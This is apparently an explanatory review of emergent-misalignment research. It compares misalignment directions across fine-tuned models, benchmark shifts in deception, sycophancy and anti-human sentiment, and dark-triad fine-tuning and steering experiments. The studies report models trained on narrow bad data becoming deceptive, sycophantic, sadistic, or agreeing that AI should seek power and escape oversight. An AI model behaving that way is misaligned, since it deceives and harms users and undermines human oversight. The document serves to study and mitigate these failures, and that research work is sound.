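If the differences were spread equally over four directions, the ratio would be 4. If one direction had a variance of 7 and the others 1 each, it would be 10² / 52, or about 1.9. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the ratio in the model's last layer was 10.5% lower than in the original model, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than after fine-tuning on secure code. Moving every character the same distance in a "toxic" direction would leave the ratio unchanged, so such a shift can't fully explain the drop. But the effect was small and uneven in most other layers, and the excess averaged only about half a percentage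 point over all 94 layers.

The activation result comes from one training run of Qwen3-235B for each kind of code, and fine-tuning damaged the model more generally. Its coherence score in open conversation fell from 99 out of 100 to 51 after insecure code and 46 after secure code. GPT-4o stayed coherent, at 96, so its survey answers are better evidence for collapse than Qwen3-235B's activations. The characters' average answers also moved further apart after insecure code, by 70% on average, which is odd because a model that can't tell its characters apart might be expected to make them more alike. Costa and Vicente interpret the change as a loss of nuance, with characters ending up at opposite extremes.

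Their best argument against a pure toxic persona comes from the survey without any role-play. When they told the original models to play a toxic character, the models gave low ratings to care and fairness. Most of the models trained on insecure code gave high ratings to nearly everything, including care and fairness. If a toxic persona had replaced the Assistant, we might expect these models to rate care and fairness low too, unless the persona was lying.

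Collapse alone doesn't explain the steering results, though. Adding the toxic persona latent to the original GPT-4o, whose ability to play characters was intact, was enough to make it misaligned. Re-alignment also took only 120 examples of secure code, which would hardly be enough to rebuild a damaged system of characters. This suggests that little was broken. Costa and Vicente think both things can happen in the same model, and that the toxic persona latent could reflect either.

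The two accounts call for different treatments. If fine-tuning has only changed which character the Assistant is, weakening the toxic character or restoring the helpful one should be enough. If the model has lost some of the distinction between helpful and harmful, it would need to relearn that distinction. Costa and Vicente suggest an experiment to distinguish the accounts. Researchers would train a model on harmful data while also rewarding it for answering the surveys in character as it did before. If the model still became malicious, emergent misalignment would not require collapse. If it didn't, collapse may be part of the cause, or the extra training may have kept the model from changing at all.

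## Do differently trained models become misaligned along the same direction?

In GPT-4o, the toxic persona latent became more active after training on insecure code and after training on several kinds of bad advice. But a sparse autoencoder only shows changes in the features it has learned. Other researchers skip the autoencoder, calculate a misalignment direction for each fine-tuned model, and compare the directions. If bad medical advice and insecure code shift a model in the same direction, the two kinds of training share a representation, and removing that direction might undo the misalignment from both.

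### How to calculate and compare directions

A researcher can calculate a misalignment direction in the same way as the hostility direction described earlier, using a fine-tuned model's own answers. Misaligned models usually give good answers as well as bad ones, so she has a second model grade them and compares the two groups at a chosen layer:

misalignment direction = average for misaligned answers − average for aligned answers

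Both averages come from the same model, so subtracting one from the other removes anything common to all of its answers. In a two-dimensional example with invented numbers, if the average is (5, 2) for misaligned answers and (2, −2) for aligned ones, the difference is (3, 4). This has length 5, and dividing by 5 gives the direction (0.6, 0.8).

To compare the directions of two models, a and b, she calculates their cosine similarity:

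cosine = (a₁ × b₁ + a₂ × b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b)

The cosine of the angle between two models' directions is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. If the first model's direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the second's is (1, 0), the cosine is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6.

In thousands of dimensions, almost any two random directions are nearly at right angles. For a model with 5,120 numbers in its activations, the cosine between them is typically about 1 / √5,120 = 0.014 in size. A cosine of 0.8 is therefore not due to chance, but the directions are still 37 degrees apart. Deleting one direction from a model's activations shortens the other to √(1 − cosine²) of its length, which leaves 60% of the length at a cosine of 0.8 and 98% at 0.2.

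A high cosine also doesn't show that misalignment is a single disposition, because each direction is an average over many kinds of bad answer. Suppose spiteful answers lie along (1, 0) and cruel ones along (0, 1). If half of one model's bad answers are spiteful, compared with 70% of another's, and the rest are cruel, their average directions are (0.5, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.3). These have a cosine of 0.93, even though spite and cruelty are at right angles in both models. The studies described here grade answers on a single scale of misalignment, harm or evilness, so they can't rule out this kind of mixture.

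### Models trained on bad advice

The best-known evidence for a common direction is *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, published by Anna Soligo and colleagues in June 2025. They studied models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations about extreme sports. According to Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the cosines between the models' directions were above 0.8 at all but four layers, and the models had all started from the same saved weights. Soligo and colleagues also found that a direction taken from one fine-tuned model could suppress misalignment in others, so the shared direction affected the models' behavior as well as appearing in their activations.

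Misalignment may still have more than one dimension. Fine-tuning often trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. The smallest kind, a rank-one adapter, can add only one fixed direction to a layer's activations, in varying amounts. Hunter, in *Geometric Structure of Emergent Misalignment*, an unreviewed draft, notes that Soligo's group made models misaligned with rank-one adapters. But Nadaf reports a cosine of only 0.04 between the misalignment direction and the rank-one adapter. So two directions almost at right angles can lead to the same behaviour, perhaps because later layers turn one into the other. Successfully deleting a direction shows that the behaviour depends on it at that point in the network, but the model may have other ways to produce the behaviour.

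*Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) looked directly for the number of dimensions involved in misalignment. In models that process images as well as text, it broke down the activations behind misaligned answers into components ranked by strength. The top ten accounted for more than 60% to 70% of the information. Ten is very few compared with the thousands available, but it is more than one, and some of the ten may reflect what the answers were about rather than misalignment.

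Later results on advice data mostly agree with those of Soligo and colleagues. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six datasets and calculated a direction for harmful answers in each model. The cosines between directions were 0.65 to 0.81 among the medical, financial and sports models, and 0.81 between the models trained on bad legal and bad security advice. The medical direction had cosines of 0.70 to 0.72 with the legal and security directions.

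Nadaf measured how training on medical, financial and sports advice shifted the activations of Qwen2.5-14B. After Nadaf removed a component common to all the shifts, an index of their remaining overlap was 0.90. The index was 0.11 for random adapters of matched size, so a fair baseline for unrelated training is well above the theoretical 0.014.

Hunter compared two Llama-3.1-8B models that different researchers had trained on bad medical advice, and the cosine between their directions was 0.85. This is a single comparison in a different model, but it suggests that a cosine of 0.8 between models trained on different datasets may be close to the highest we could expect.

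### Models trained on code

Medical, financial and sports advice differ in subject but share a format, in which a user asks what to do and the assistant tells them. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether this format explains the agreement. Using data in several formats, they calculated directions for fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B and Olmo-3.1-32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

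One of their datasets contains unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote some data as code without changing its content, so the recorder example became a request for a Python function that returns the assistant's favourite music.

| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine | Range across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
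| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and medical advice written as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes written as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

The model trained on harmless opinions about music in a chat format had almost the same misalignment direction as the one trained on dangerous medical advice. Rewriting the medical advice as code changed this direction much more than replacing it with opinions about music did. The code versions also produced 52.5% less misalignment on average than advice versions with the same content.

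Noise could explain some of the low cosines. A model that rarely misbehaves provides few bad answers to average, so its direction is less certain, which usually pulls cosines towards zero. The medical direction in Olmo can't be very noisy, since its cosine with the financial one was 0.77, but the insecure-code direction might be. Noise is a poorer explanation for the cosines that stayed below zero at every layer.

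Li and colleagues then deleted directions from the Olmo model trained on medical advice. The model gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time before any deletion and 1.30% after they deleted its own direction. When they deleted the insecure-code model's direction instead, the rate rose to 15.28%.

This rise is unexpected because, if the two directions are almost at right angles, deleting one should leave the other nearly intact, and misalignment should stay at about 4.5%. One possible reason is that projection sets the amount of a direction to zero even if it was negative. If the medical model's activations normally had an amount of −3 along the insecure-code direction, deleting that direction would raise the amount to 0, pushing the model towards the insecure-code model's kind of misalignment. The deleted direction might also have overlapped with something protective, like the assistant latents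 in GPT-4o. Deleting a random direction would show whether any edit of this size makes the model worse, but the reported comparison doesn't include that test. The result does show that deleting a direction taken from one misaligned model can make another more misaligned.

Li and colleagues also argue that emergent misalignment isn't a switch to a generally evil persona. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the training data in the model's activation space before fine-tuning. In 12 combinations of model and dataset, the fine-tuned models gave less evil answers to more distant prompts. The average rank correlation was −0.73, where −1 would mean that evilness always fell as distance grew. The correlation overstates how well distance predicts the answer to any one prompt, because the researchers averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer that worked best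 for each model.

When they told four original models to act evil, the correlation between distance and evilness averaged only −0.08 and showed no consistent pattern, ranging from −0.66 in Olmo to 0.69 in Gemma, a Google model. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the same four models averaged −0.75. But this comparison concerns how misaligned a model is on each prompt, not the direction of its misalignment. A model could have a single misalignment direction and move further along it when a prompt resembles its training data. The distance results therefore count against a persona that is equally active everywhere, but they are compatible with the conditional personas that Dubiński and colleagues described.

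### Misalignment from harmless data

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, found directions that were even less alike. They trained four small Llama and Qwen models on examples of behaviour that was acceptable in context, then tested them in a context where the same behaviour would be wrong. For example, selecting by sex is normal when breeding livestock but wrong when hiring.

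After training on examples like the breeding ones, the models gave misaligned answers to between 29% and 51% of the questions about gender equality, up from 3.4% or less. Training on examples that encouraged sharing research data raised the share of misaligned answers to privacy questions from 2.4% or less to between 12% and 31%. Training on the third dataset, which described risky behaviour such as animals leaping from cliffs, made the models' advice on physical safety worse. None of the fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers to more than 2% of the general questions used to detect emergent misalignment.

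Bakman and colleagues calculated a direction for each kind of misalignment, using the same method as Soligo's group. Adding a direction to the original model produced misaligned answers, but the directions were nearly at right angles to one another. Bakman and colleagues conclude that there is no single "evilness" vector across these datasets.

That conclusion is right for these datasets, but it doesn't contradict the findings on bad advice. A model that carries a habit from livestock breeding into hiring is applying it in the wrong context, and nothing suggests that it intends harm. The training also produced no broad misalignment that a common direction could have caused. The experiment does show that a grader can label habits "misaligned" even when they have nothing in common inside the model. A direction for malice could exist even though no single direction covers everything a grader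 would label misaligned.

### The same attention heads

Two models can have similar activations but produce them with different parts of the network. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for these parts in three versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, which they trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They focused on attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words in a text to the current one. Each layer of this model has 16 heads.

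They calculated each model's misalignment direction from 50 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. They then put the output of one attention head from a fine-tuned model into the original model and measured how far this moved the activations at layer 23 towards the misalignment direction. They did this for all 368 heads in the earlier layers and kept the five with the largest effect for each fine-tuned model.

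Three heads were in the top five for all three models. If each model's top five were drawn at random, we would expect about 0.001 heads to be in all three lists (368 × (5/368)³). But some heads may strongly affect layer 23 whatever a model has learned, so the overlap alone doesn't show that these heads cause misalignment.

To test that, Haseeb and Tahir had each model answer nine other questions, 16 times each, while they replaced the outputs of its top five heads with those of the original model. For comparison, they did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

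| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The top five heads clearly matter, but some misalignment remained, including most of the medical model's. The share of coherent answers did not fall, so the improvement didn't come from the models breaking down.

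Haseeb and Tahir also moved the outputs of the three shared heads from one fine-tuned model to another, then compared how likely the receiving model was to give prepared misaligned answers and prepared aligned ones. The transplanted outputs had 59% to 119% of the effect of the receiving model's own, so the heads seem to work similarly in all three models. However, the test used fixed answers, all written by the medical model, which may have made the models look more alike. It also covered only nine questions and one model of this size, which is limited evidence for a general claim. The experiment strengthens the case that different kinds of bad advice change the same components, but none of the three models was trained on code, where the directions diverge.

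### Format, model or layer?

The choice of layer doesn't explain why the studies disagree. Li and colleagues found that, at every layer, the advice directions were similar to each other and the medical and insecure-code directions were nearly at right angles. The training method doesn't explain it well either. Li and colleagues adjusted all of a model's weights in their main experiments, while Weckauff, Nadaf, and Haseeb and Tahir used adapters, but Olmo's medical and financial directions were still similar.

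Format explains more of the results. Weckauff and colleagues' legal and security data consisted of advice, and the resulting directions resembled the medical one. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the subject and the task of the training data separately. Misalignment spread more evenly across subjects than across tasks, and it was usually strongest when the test used the same task as the training. For example, models trained to be bad tutors misbehaved on tutoring prompts much more than models trained to give bad critiques.

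Hunter's medical direction was an exception. It was far from the financial and sports directions, even though the same research group trained all three models on advice. This could be a peculiarity of Llama-3.1-8B. The draft also contradicts itself, since its introduction attributes 60% to 80% of the similarity to a shared component but its later analysis rejects a shared core. The result is weak evidence on its own, but it is a reason to repeat the comparison in more models.

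Comparing models that started from different weights is harder, because their activation spaces have different coordinates and often different numbers of dimensions. Researchers first have to fit a translation from one space to the other. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) did this for four families of models trained on insecure code. Subtracting a model's own direction reduced "code spillover", the paper's measure of misbehaviour, by 21 to 51 percentage points. Directions translated from another family also changed the behaviour, but the effect was not specific to those directions. So the families share some structure, but researchers cannot yet calculate one direction and use it for every model.

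Even within one family, code-trained and advice-trained models can share a malicious component when the cosine between their directions is low. Suppose an advice-trained model's bad answers differ from its good ones by 1 unit of malice, and a code-trained model's differ by the same 1 unit of malice plus 5 units of something related to code. The cosine between these differences, (0, 1) and (5, 1), is 1 / √26, or about 0.20, which is close to the 0.18 that Li and colleagues found for financial advice and insecure code.

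There is some evidence for a hidden overlap of this kind. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) split the changes in a model's activations into components, separately for insecure code and for toxic text. The second-strongest component for insecure code closely matched the strongest one for toxic text. A method that keeps only one direction per dataset could miss this match. Weckauff and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to recognise harmful answers from one model's activations, and these worked better than chance on every other model, including the one trained on insecure code.

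Deleting the advice direction from a model trained on insecure code would be more informative than deleting the insecure-code direction from a medical model. If the two directions share a malicious component, the code model's broad misalignment should fall, even if it still writes insecure code. If it doesn't fall, the code model probably produces its bad answers some other way. Deleting the insecure-code direction from a medical model can't settle the question, because that direction may consist mostly of things unrelated to malice.

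## Do harmful behaviours in models rise and fall together?

Psychologists inferred D from correlations between traits across thousands of people. The equivalent for language models is to fine-tune many of them, measure several harmful behaviours separately in each, and check whether the models that get much worse on one also get much worse on the others. The research on misalignment directions can't show whether this happens, because it graded every answer on a single scale.

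### Eight behaviours in 104 models

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models separately on each of 13 datasets, producing 104 models. The datasets include insecure code, wrong advice about cars, careers and law, sycophantic answers, and answers written to be evil. The researchers tested every model on EMERGE, their benchmark of 3,202 prompts, with about 400 for each of eight behaviours. For each model, they left out prompts on the subject of its own training data. For example, they didn't ask a model trained on insecure code to write malware, because that would show only that it had learned what it was trained on.

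Two other language models scored each answer from 0 to 100, and an answer below 30 counted as misaligned. Some models misbehaved often even before fine-tuning, so Domingues and colleagues expressed each change as a share of the room left to get worse:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

Before fine-tuning, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B gave deceptive answers to the deception prompts 46% of the time. Fine-tuning added about 24 percentage points on average, out of a possible 54, so the shift is 0.24 / 0.54 = 0.44. A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means the model now misbehaves every time.

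The researchers also trained a control for each fine-tuned model on good answers, nearly always to the same prompts. The table gives the average shifts across all models and datasets.

| Behaviour | What the prompts test | Shift after bad data | Shift after good data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Denying a known fact under pressure | 0.43 | −0.11 |
| Hallucination | Giving false answers to factual questions | 0.25 | 0.03 |
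| Discrimination | Guessing from a stereotype when the facts don't settle the question | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Anti-human sentiment | Agreeing that AI should seek power or escape oversight | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Abusive content | Writing insults or agreeing with hateful statements | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Dangerous content | Helping with fraud, violence and other harm | 0.18 | −0.02 |
| Sycophancy | Agreeing with a user's mistakes or politics | 0.13 | 0.00 |
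| Weapons | Helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | 0.04 | −0.02 |

The controls hardly changed, apart from becoming less deceptive, so the content of the training answers matters, not just fine-tuning itself. The one clear exception was Mistral's Ministral-3-14B, which got noticeably worse even after training on secure code, with an average shift of 0.275.

EMERGE has no category for spite or sadism, and several of its eight behaviours don't require ill will. A model can invent a date or agree with a user's bad arithmetic without meaning any harm. This helps in working out what the behaviours have in common.

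### One large component

Domingues and colleagues calculated the principal components of the eight shifts. The first component is the weighted sum of the shifts that captures as much as possible of the variation between the fine-tuned models, and each later component captures as much as possible of what is left. The first captured 77.5% of the variation and gave every behaviour a positive weight, so the models that had become more abusive also tended to discriminate more, help more with dangerous requests and make up more facts. The second captured 9.8% and was mostly deception, and the third captured 4.1% and was mostly help with weapons.

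The participation ratio, which Costa and Vicente applied to role-played characters, turns these shares into an effective number of dimensions:

1 / (0.775² + 0.098² + 0.041² + …) = 1.63

The answer would be 1 if the eight behaviours always rose and fell together, and 8 if they were unrelated and varied equally. When the researchers shuffled the behaviour labels to break any real connection, they got 7.38. They repeated the analysis with plain differences in rates instead of shifts and got 1.67, so the formula for shifts didn't create the result.

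In the human data, the first factor explained only 30% of the variance in answers to 118 statements about dark traits. This comparison makes the models' first factor look relatively stronger than it is, though, because the human figure is based on single answers, whereas each shift in EMERGE is an average over hundreds of prompts.

### Malevolence, or how well the training worked?

The first component could be a general malevolence that fine-tuning increases or decreases, or it could measure how strongly fine-tuning affected each model, regardless of what the training data contained.

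The answer depends heavily on which differences are analysed. Some datasets do more damage than others, and Domingues and colleagues removed these differences first by subtracting the average shift for all eight models trained on the same dataset from each model's shift. For example, if a medical dataset raised abuse by 0.3 on average and by 0.7 in Ministral, Ministral's figure would be 0.4. The remaining variation mainly reflects how differently the eight models reacted to the same data.

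The models reacted very differently. Averaged over the datasets, Ministral had the largest shift on all eight behaviours, with an average of 0.565. Llama-3.3-70B came next at 0.306. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B was close to zero on every behaviour, averaging 0.001. The first component is bound to be large when one model shifts a lot on every behaviour and another barely shifts.

Suppose one model absorbs 60% of what its training data teaches and another absorbs 10%. If full absorption would raise abuse by 1.0 and sycophancy by 0.5, they rise by 0.6 and 0.3 in the first model, and by 0.1 and 0.05 in the second. Abuse and sycophancy then correlate perfectly across such models, even if they depend on unrelated parts of the network. Similarly, pupils who do their homework improve in both French and chemistry, although these are separate skills.

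There is some direct evidence for this reading. Two of the 13 datasets taught behaviours that EMERGE also measures, hallucination and sycophancy, and the researchers recorded how well each model learned them. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between how much a model learned to hallucinate from the hallucination data and its average shift over all datasets and behaviours is 0.83. For sycophancy, it is 0.57. Without Qwen3.8-27B and Google's Gemma-4-31B, which hardly learned either behaviour and hardly became misaligned, the correlations drop to 0.60 and about zero. The check is also rough because it used only 23 hallucination questions and 71 sycophancy questions.

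The adapter that the researchers trained may have had less effect on Qwen3.8-27B because it changes the attention part of only 16 of the model's 64 layers, as the other 48 use a different mechanism. If so, the result does not show how malevolent Qwen3.8-27B could become under another kind of training.

Hallucination also followed the average of all eight behaviours more closely than any other behaviour, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Abusive content was next at 0.91, and dangerous content was at only 0.80. If the first component were malice, we'd expect the openly malicious behaviours to be closest to it. But a malicious character could also give false answers on purpose, and the benchmark doesn't distinguish lies from mistakes. Sycophancy fits the malevolence reading better, since it is not especially malicious and had a weaker correlation of 0.74.

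The two readings also overlap. If bad data works by strengthening a malicious character, as Marks and colleagues suggest, then a model that absorbs more of the data will be more malicious, and the component will measure both absorption and malice. Domingues and colleagues call it a "how much" axis, which leaves open what quantity it measures.

Researchers could get a better answer from the same 104 models by subtracting the average for each model instead of the average for each dataset. That would remove the difference between models that learn easily and models that don't, and would show whether the datasets that make a given model more abusive also make it more dangerous. A second component analysis on those numbers would test more fairly whether harmful behaviours rise and fall together, although datasets also differ in how strongly they affect models.

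### The same score, different behaviour

Most research on emergent misalignment reports one number, the percentage of misaligned answers to the eight questions that Betley and colleagues used. Domingues and colleagues ran these questions on all 104 models to see how well that percentage predicts the rest of a model's behaviour.

The score is a good guide to the overall amount of change. Its rank correlation with the average shift was 0.84. Models with the same score, which apparently means scores within 0.05 of each other, typically differed by 0.041 in their average shift, compared with 0.243 for models with different scores.

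The score is a poor guide to which behaviours changed. Among 1,317 pairs of models with the same score, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, and the largest difference in a pair was typically 0.28. Taking the largest of eight differences inflates the figure, so the researchers also compared each model with itself on random resamples of the prompts. In that comparison, the largest difference was typically only 0.07.

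These figures are compatible with a first component that explains 77.5% of the variance. Models paired by score have roughly the same overall amount of misalignment, so differences within a pair come mostly from the remaining components. Similarly, two people with the same D score can differ in how spiteful they are. The pairs also include models trained on different datasets, whereas the component analysis removed the average differences between datasets.

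Deception accounts for 63% of the cases in which the largest difference in a pair exceeded 0.20, and discrimination for 21%. Part of deception's share may come from how shifts are calculated. Gemma-4-31B already gave deceptive answers 70% of the time, so a rise of 12 percentage points counted as a shift of 0.425. The same rise from a starting rate of zero would have counted as a shift of 0.12.

The eight questions usually used to test for misalignment can miss harmful changes in a model. Over all eight models, datasets of insecure code and wrong mathematics produced no misaligned answers to these questions, but insecure code shifted discrimination by 0.18 and wrong mathematics shifted deception by 0.31.

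Profiles converge at the top of the range, where those of five models with scores between 0.45 and 0.48 largely overlapped. Severe misalignment may look much the same whatever caused it, or, as Domingues and colleagues suggest, models that already behave badly in every respect may have little room left to differ.

These results fit the earlier finding that OpenAI's ten latents had different misalignment profiles. Models with the same overall score often differ in discrimination or deception, so a low overall score would be weak evidence that a model was neither spiteful nor sadistic.

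### Training models on personality questionnaires

Researchers can compare models with human personality more directly by giving people and models the same tests. In Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, 318 adults filled in the Short Dark Triad and an empathy questionnaire that includes affective dissonance, the enjoyment of other people's suffering, and 277 of them also completed gambling games, moral dilemmas and tasks in which they could lie for money.

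Lulla and colleagues tried to predict each dark trait from all the other measures. This worked best for psychopathy, where the predictions explained about 54% of the variance in people whose data had not been used to make them. Nearly all the useful predictors concerned feelings. People high in psychopathy shared others' feelings less and took more pleasure in others' distress. For narcissism the equivalent figure was −9%, worse than guessing the average for everyone. The researchers report that narcissists told more selfish lies, but a model that predicts so badly is weak evidence for that claim.

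Lulla and colleagues also repeated the network analysis by Gojković and colleagues, which they say found affective dissonance (enjoying other people's suffering) to be the strongest link between the three traits. In the new data it came third, behind affective resonance (sharing other people's feelings) and psychopathy. Lulla and colleagues still describe it as the central deficit. It is safer to conclude that dark traits go with a lack of shared feeling, and that enjoyment of suffering is close to the centre of the group but isn't clearly what connects the traits.

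For the second half of the study, Lulla and colleagues turned personality questionnaires into training data. Each example paired a statement with the darkest possible answer, either "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree". There were 36 statements for Machiavellianism, 40 for narcissism and 64 for psychopathy. The OpenAI models got only 44 of the psychopathy statements because the other 20 broke OpenAI's usage rules. One of the Machiavellianism statements, about having to cut corners to get ahead, also appeared in the original studies of D. A fourth dataset combined the statements for all three traits. They fine-tuned seven base models from OpenAI, Google and Meta on each dataset, and again on a reversed version with the kindest possible answers, producing 56 models in total.

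They then gave the models the Short Dark Triad, which shares no statements with the training data. Scores run from 1 to 5.

| Training data | Machiavellianism score | Narcissism score | Psychopathy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.73 | 2.65 | 2.16 |
| Machiavellian answers | 4.22 | 3.60 | 3.86 |
| Narcissistic answers | 3.81 | 3.69 | 3.36 |
| Psychopathic answers | 3.96 | 3.44 | 3.58 |
| All three | 3.99 | 3.76 | 3.57 |

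Training on one trait raised scores on all three. Psychopathy rose more after training on Machiavellian answers than after training on psychopathic ones, and every version scored higher on Machiavellianism than on the other two traits, whichever trait it was trained on. The missing 20 statements may have weakened the psychopathy training, but the general pattern is hard to explain if the models had learned each trait separately. The traits also fell together. After training on the kindest answers, the average over the three scales was 1.89, compared with about 2.5 for the untrained models in the table.

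Sadistic enjoyment also rose. On a scale reversed so that 5 means the most enjoyment of others' suffering, the average score went from 1.36 before fine-tuning to 3.61 after training on Machiavellian answers, 3.11 after psychopathic ones and 2.83 after narcissistic ones. The Machiavellian statements produced the largest increase, though they were about flattery, lying, money and control, and none mentioned enjoying anyone's pain. This is the clearest sign in these studies that training a model on other dark traits can also make it more sadistic.

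It is less clear how far the result extends to behaviour. The models were trained to answer a questionnaire, and the Short Dark Triad is another questionnaire. The training files also contained a system prompt, a standing instruction to the model, stating that it had been trained to simulate personality profiles and should "emulate behavioral patterns associated with specific traits." A model could follow this by working out what sort of person agrees with the questionnaire's statements and answering everything else as that person would. Lulla and colleagues acknowledge that the fine-tuned models had limited general usability because they had overfitted to short answers.

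The moral dilemmas were somewhat further from the training data. The base models endorsed harmful actions with little to justify them in 22% of cases, and the four kinds of dark model did so in 40% to 54%. As in EMERGE, the results varied a lot between models. On several measures, the standard deviation within one kind of training was about one point on the five-point scale, so part of the pattern could again be explained by some base models learning more from the training than others.

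### Steering three dark features

Steering changes one model directly, which avoids the difficulty of comparing models that absorb training to different degrees. In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B using features from a sparse autoencoder. To find the features, they had the model respond to 140 questionnaire statements twice, once as a ruthless manipulator and once as a kind and honest person, and looked for those whose activity differed most between the two sets of answers. They chose three, labelled "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without consequences".

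Turning up all three features raised the model's average on a test of 12 short scenarios from 1.38 to 2.15 on a scale from 1 to 5. The model became more willing to report a colleague's mistake for its own advantage and to claim credit for a team's work (both from 2.0 to 4.0). Its willingness to retaliate against a public insult, the nearest thing in the test to reactive spite, rose from 2.0 to 3.4. On the empathy questionnaire, callousness roughly doubled, from 1.77 to 3.73, while the ability to read other people's emotions fell only slightly, from 3.92 to 3.50. Sadistic enjoyment rose considerably, from 1.25 to 2.33, but the model still mostly disagreed with sadistic statements.

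Turning up each feature alone had a different effect. The manipulation feature raised exploitation but not aggression or callousness. The consequences feature had the widest effect, including more callousness and a little more retaliation. The feature for disregarding expectations mainly strengthened harmful choices the model was already willing to make. Berg and Lulla conclude that the dark triad in this model consists of separable components.

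They also say that the features reinforced one another, so that their combined effect was greater than the sum of their separate effects. Their averages don't support this. Separately, the three features raised the scenario score by 0.19, 0.34 and 0.32, a total of 0.85, but together they raised it by only 0.77. A few scenarios did need all three features, including the one about retaliation.

The reported effect sizes are enormous, but they mean less than they seem to. The usual measure, Cohen's d, divides a difference by the standard deviation:

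d = (2.15 − 1.38) / 0.073 ≈ 10.6

In research on people, a difference of 0.8 standard deviations conventionally counts as large, but there the standard deviation describes how much people differ. Here it describes how much one model's average varied when it answered the same 12 questions five times. If a model gave exactly the same answers every time, its standard deviation would be zero, and any change would be infinitely large by this measure. The plain difference of 0.77 points, about a fifth of the scale's range, is more informative.

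Berg and Lulla wrote the 12 scenarios themselves, and nobody has validated them independently. Only two or three scenarios cover each kind of behaviour. The model was told it was taking a personality questionnaire and answered with a single digit, so even the "behaviour" is a rating of what it would do.

The researchers also chose three features by searching the autoencoder's labels for words such as "narcissistic". Turning these up raised the model's dark triad score from 2.56 to 2.96 and its sadistic enjoyment score from 1.25 to 1.93, but did not raise its scenario score. A model can therefore describe itself as more sadistic while making the same choices as before. The same could be true of the models that Lulla and colleagues trained on questionnaires.

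Turning the original three features down did little good. The scenario score fell from 1.38 to 1.33, which could be chance. Machiavellianism and psychopathy fell, but narcissism rose, and callousness rose from 1.77 to 2.10. In the moral dilemmas, endorsement of harmful actions rose from 20% to 40% where the harm served little purpose, and rose to 36% where it prevented something worse.

There are two likely reasons. The model already scored near the bottom of several scales, so there was little malice to remove. Also, answers to the moral dilemmas seem to change under almost any steering, since harm also rose when Berg and Lulla turned up the features they had found by label. They did not steer with random features, which would have shown how much of the increase comes from simply disturbing the model.

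### Is deception separate?

The studies disagree most clearly about lying. Berg and Lulla found that steering did not change deception at all. In EMERGE, fine-tuning on bad data increased deception in seven of the eight models. The shift in the eighth, Qwen3.8-27B, was 0.005, which was indistinguishable from zero. Lulla and colleagues gave their models three chances to tell a lie that benefited the liar and harmed someone else. The average number of lies rose from 1.03 to between 1.43 and 1.62, depending on the training data.

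The choice of model doesn't explain the difference. Llama-3.3-70B was in all of these experiments, and in EMERGE its deception shift was 0.45. (Lulla and colleagues report averages over their seven base models, so their figures don't show what Llama did in the lying game.)

Weaknesses in the tests explain some of it. Berg and Lulla used a similar lying game and got identical answers in every condition, even when they instructed the model to be a deeply Machiavellian person, so the game can't detect much. The model may also not have understood the game. When they let it explain its choices, it said that an outcome was better for itself in cases where its payoffs were equal.

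Their other evidence is better. Two of the 12 scenarios are about deception, one in which a colleague takes the blame for the model's mistake and one in which the model sells a car without mentioning a defect. The model gave both the lowest possible score with and without steering. The scores for these scenarios can rise, because the Machiavellian instruction raised the average for all 12 to 4.83, and the average could not have exceeded 4.33 if both had stayed at 1. So the steering made the model more exploitative without making it more willing to lie in these two situations. But two situations are limited evidence that exploitation and deception use separate circuits.

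The interventions also differ. Many of the EMERGE datasets consist of false answers, so they teach a model to say false things before anyone tests it for deception. Lulla and colleagues trained a model to disagree strongly with questionnaire statements such as "Honesty is the best policy in all cases". That can't be the whole explanation, because training on narcissistic answers, which hardly mention lying, led to the most lies, though the differences between the kinds of training were small. Berg and Lulla's three features came from a contrast between a manipulator and a kind person, and none of their labels mentions lying. Other features may control lying, as the separate "deception" latent in GPT-4o suggests.

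Berg and Lulla offer another explanation, that safety training has made honesty especially robust. The EMERGE results make this doubtful. Before any fine-tuning, the eight models gave deceptive answers to between 40% and 70% of the prompts that pressed them to deny a fact, and Llama did so 46% of the time. The training that made Llama refuse to hide a car's defect evidently didn't make it honest in general.

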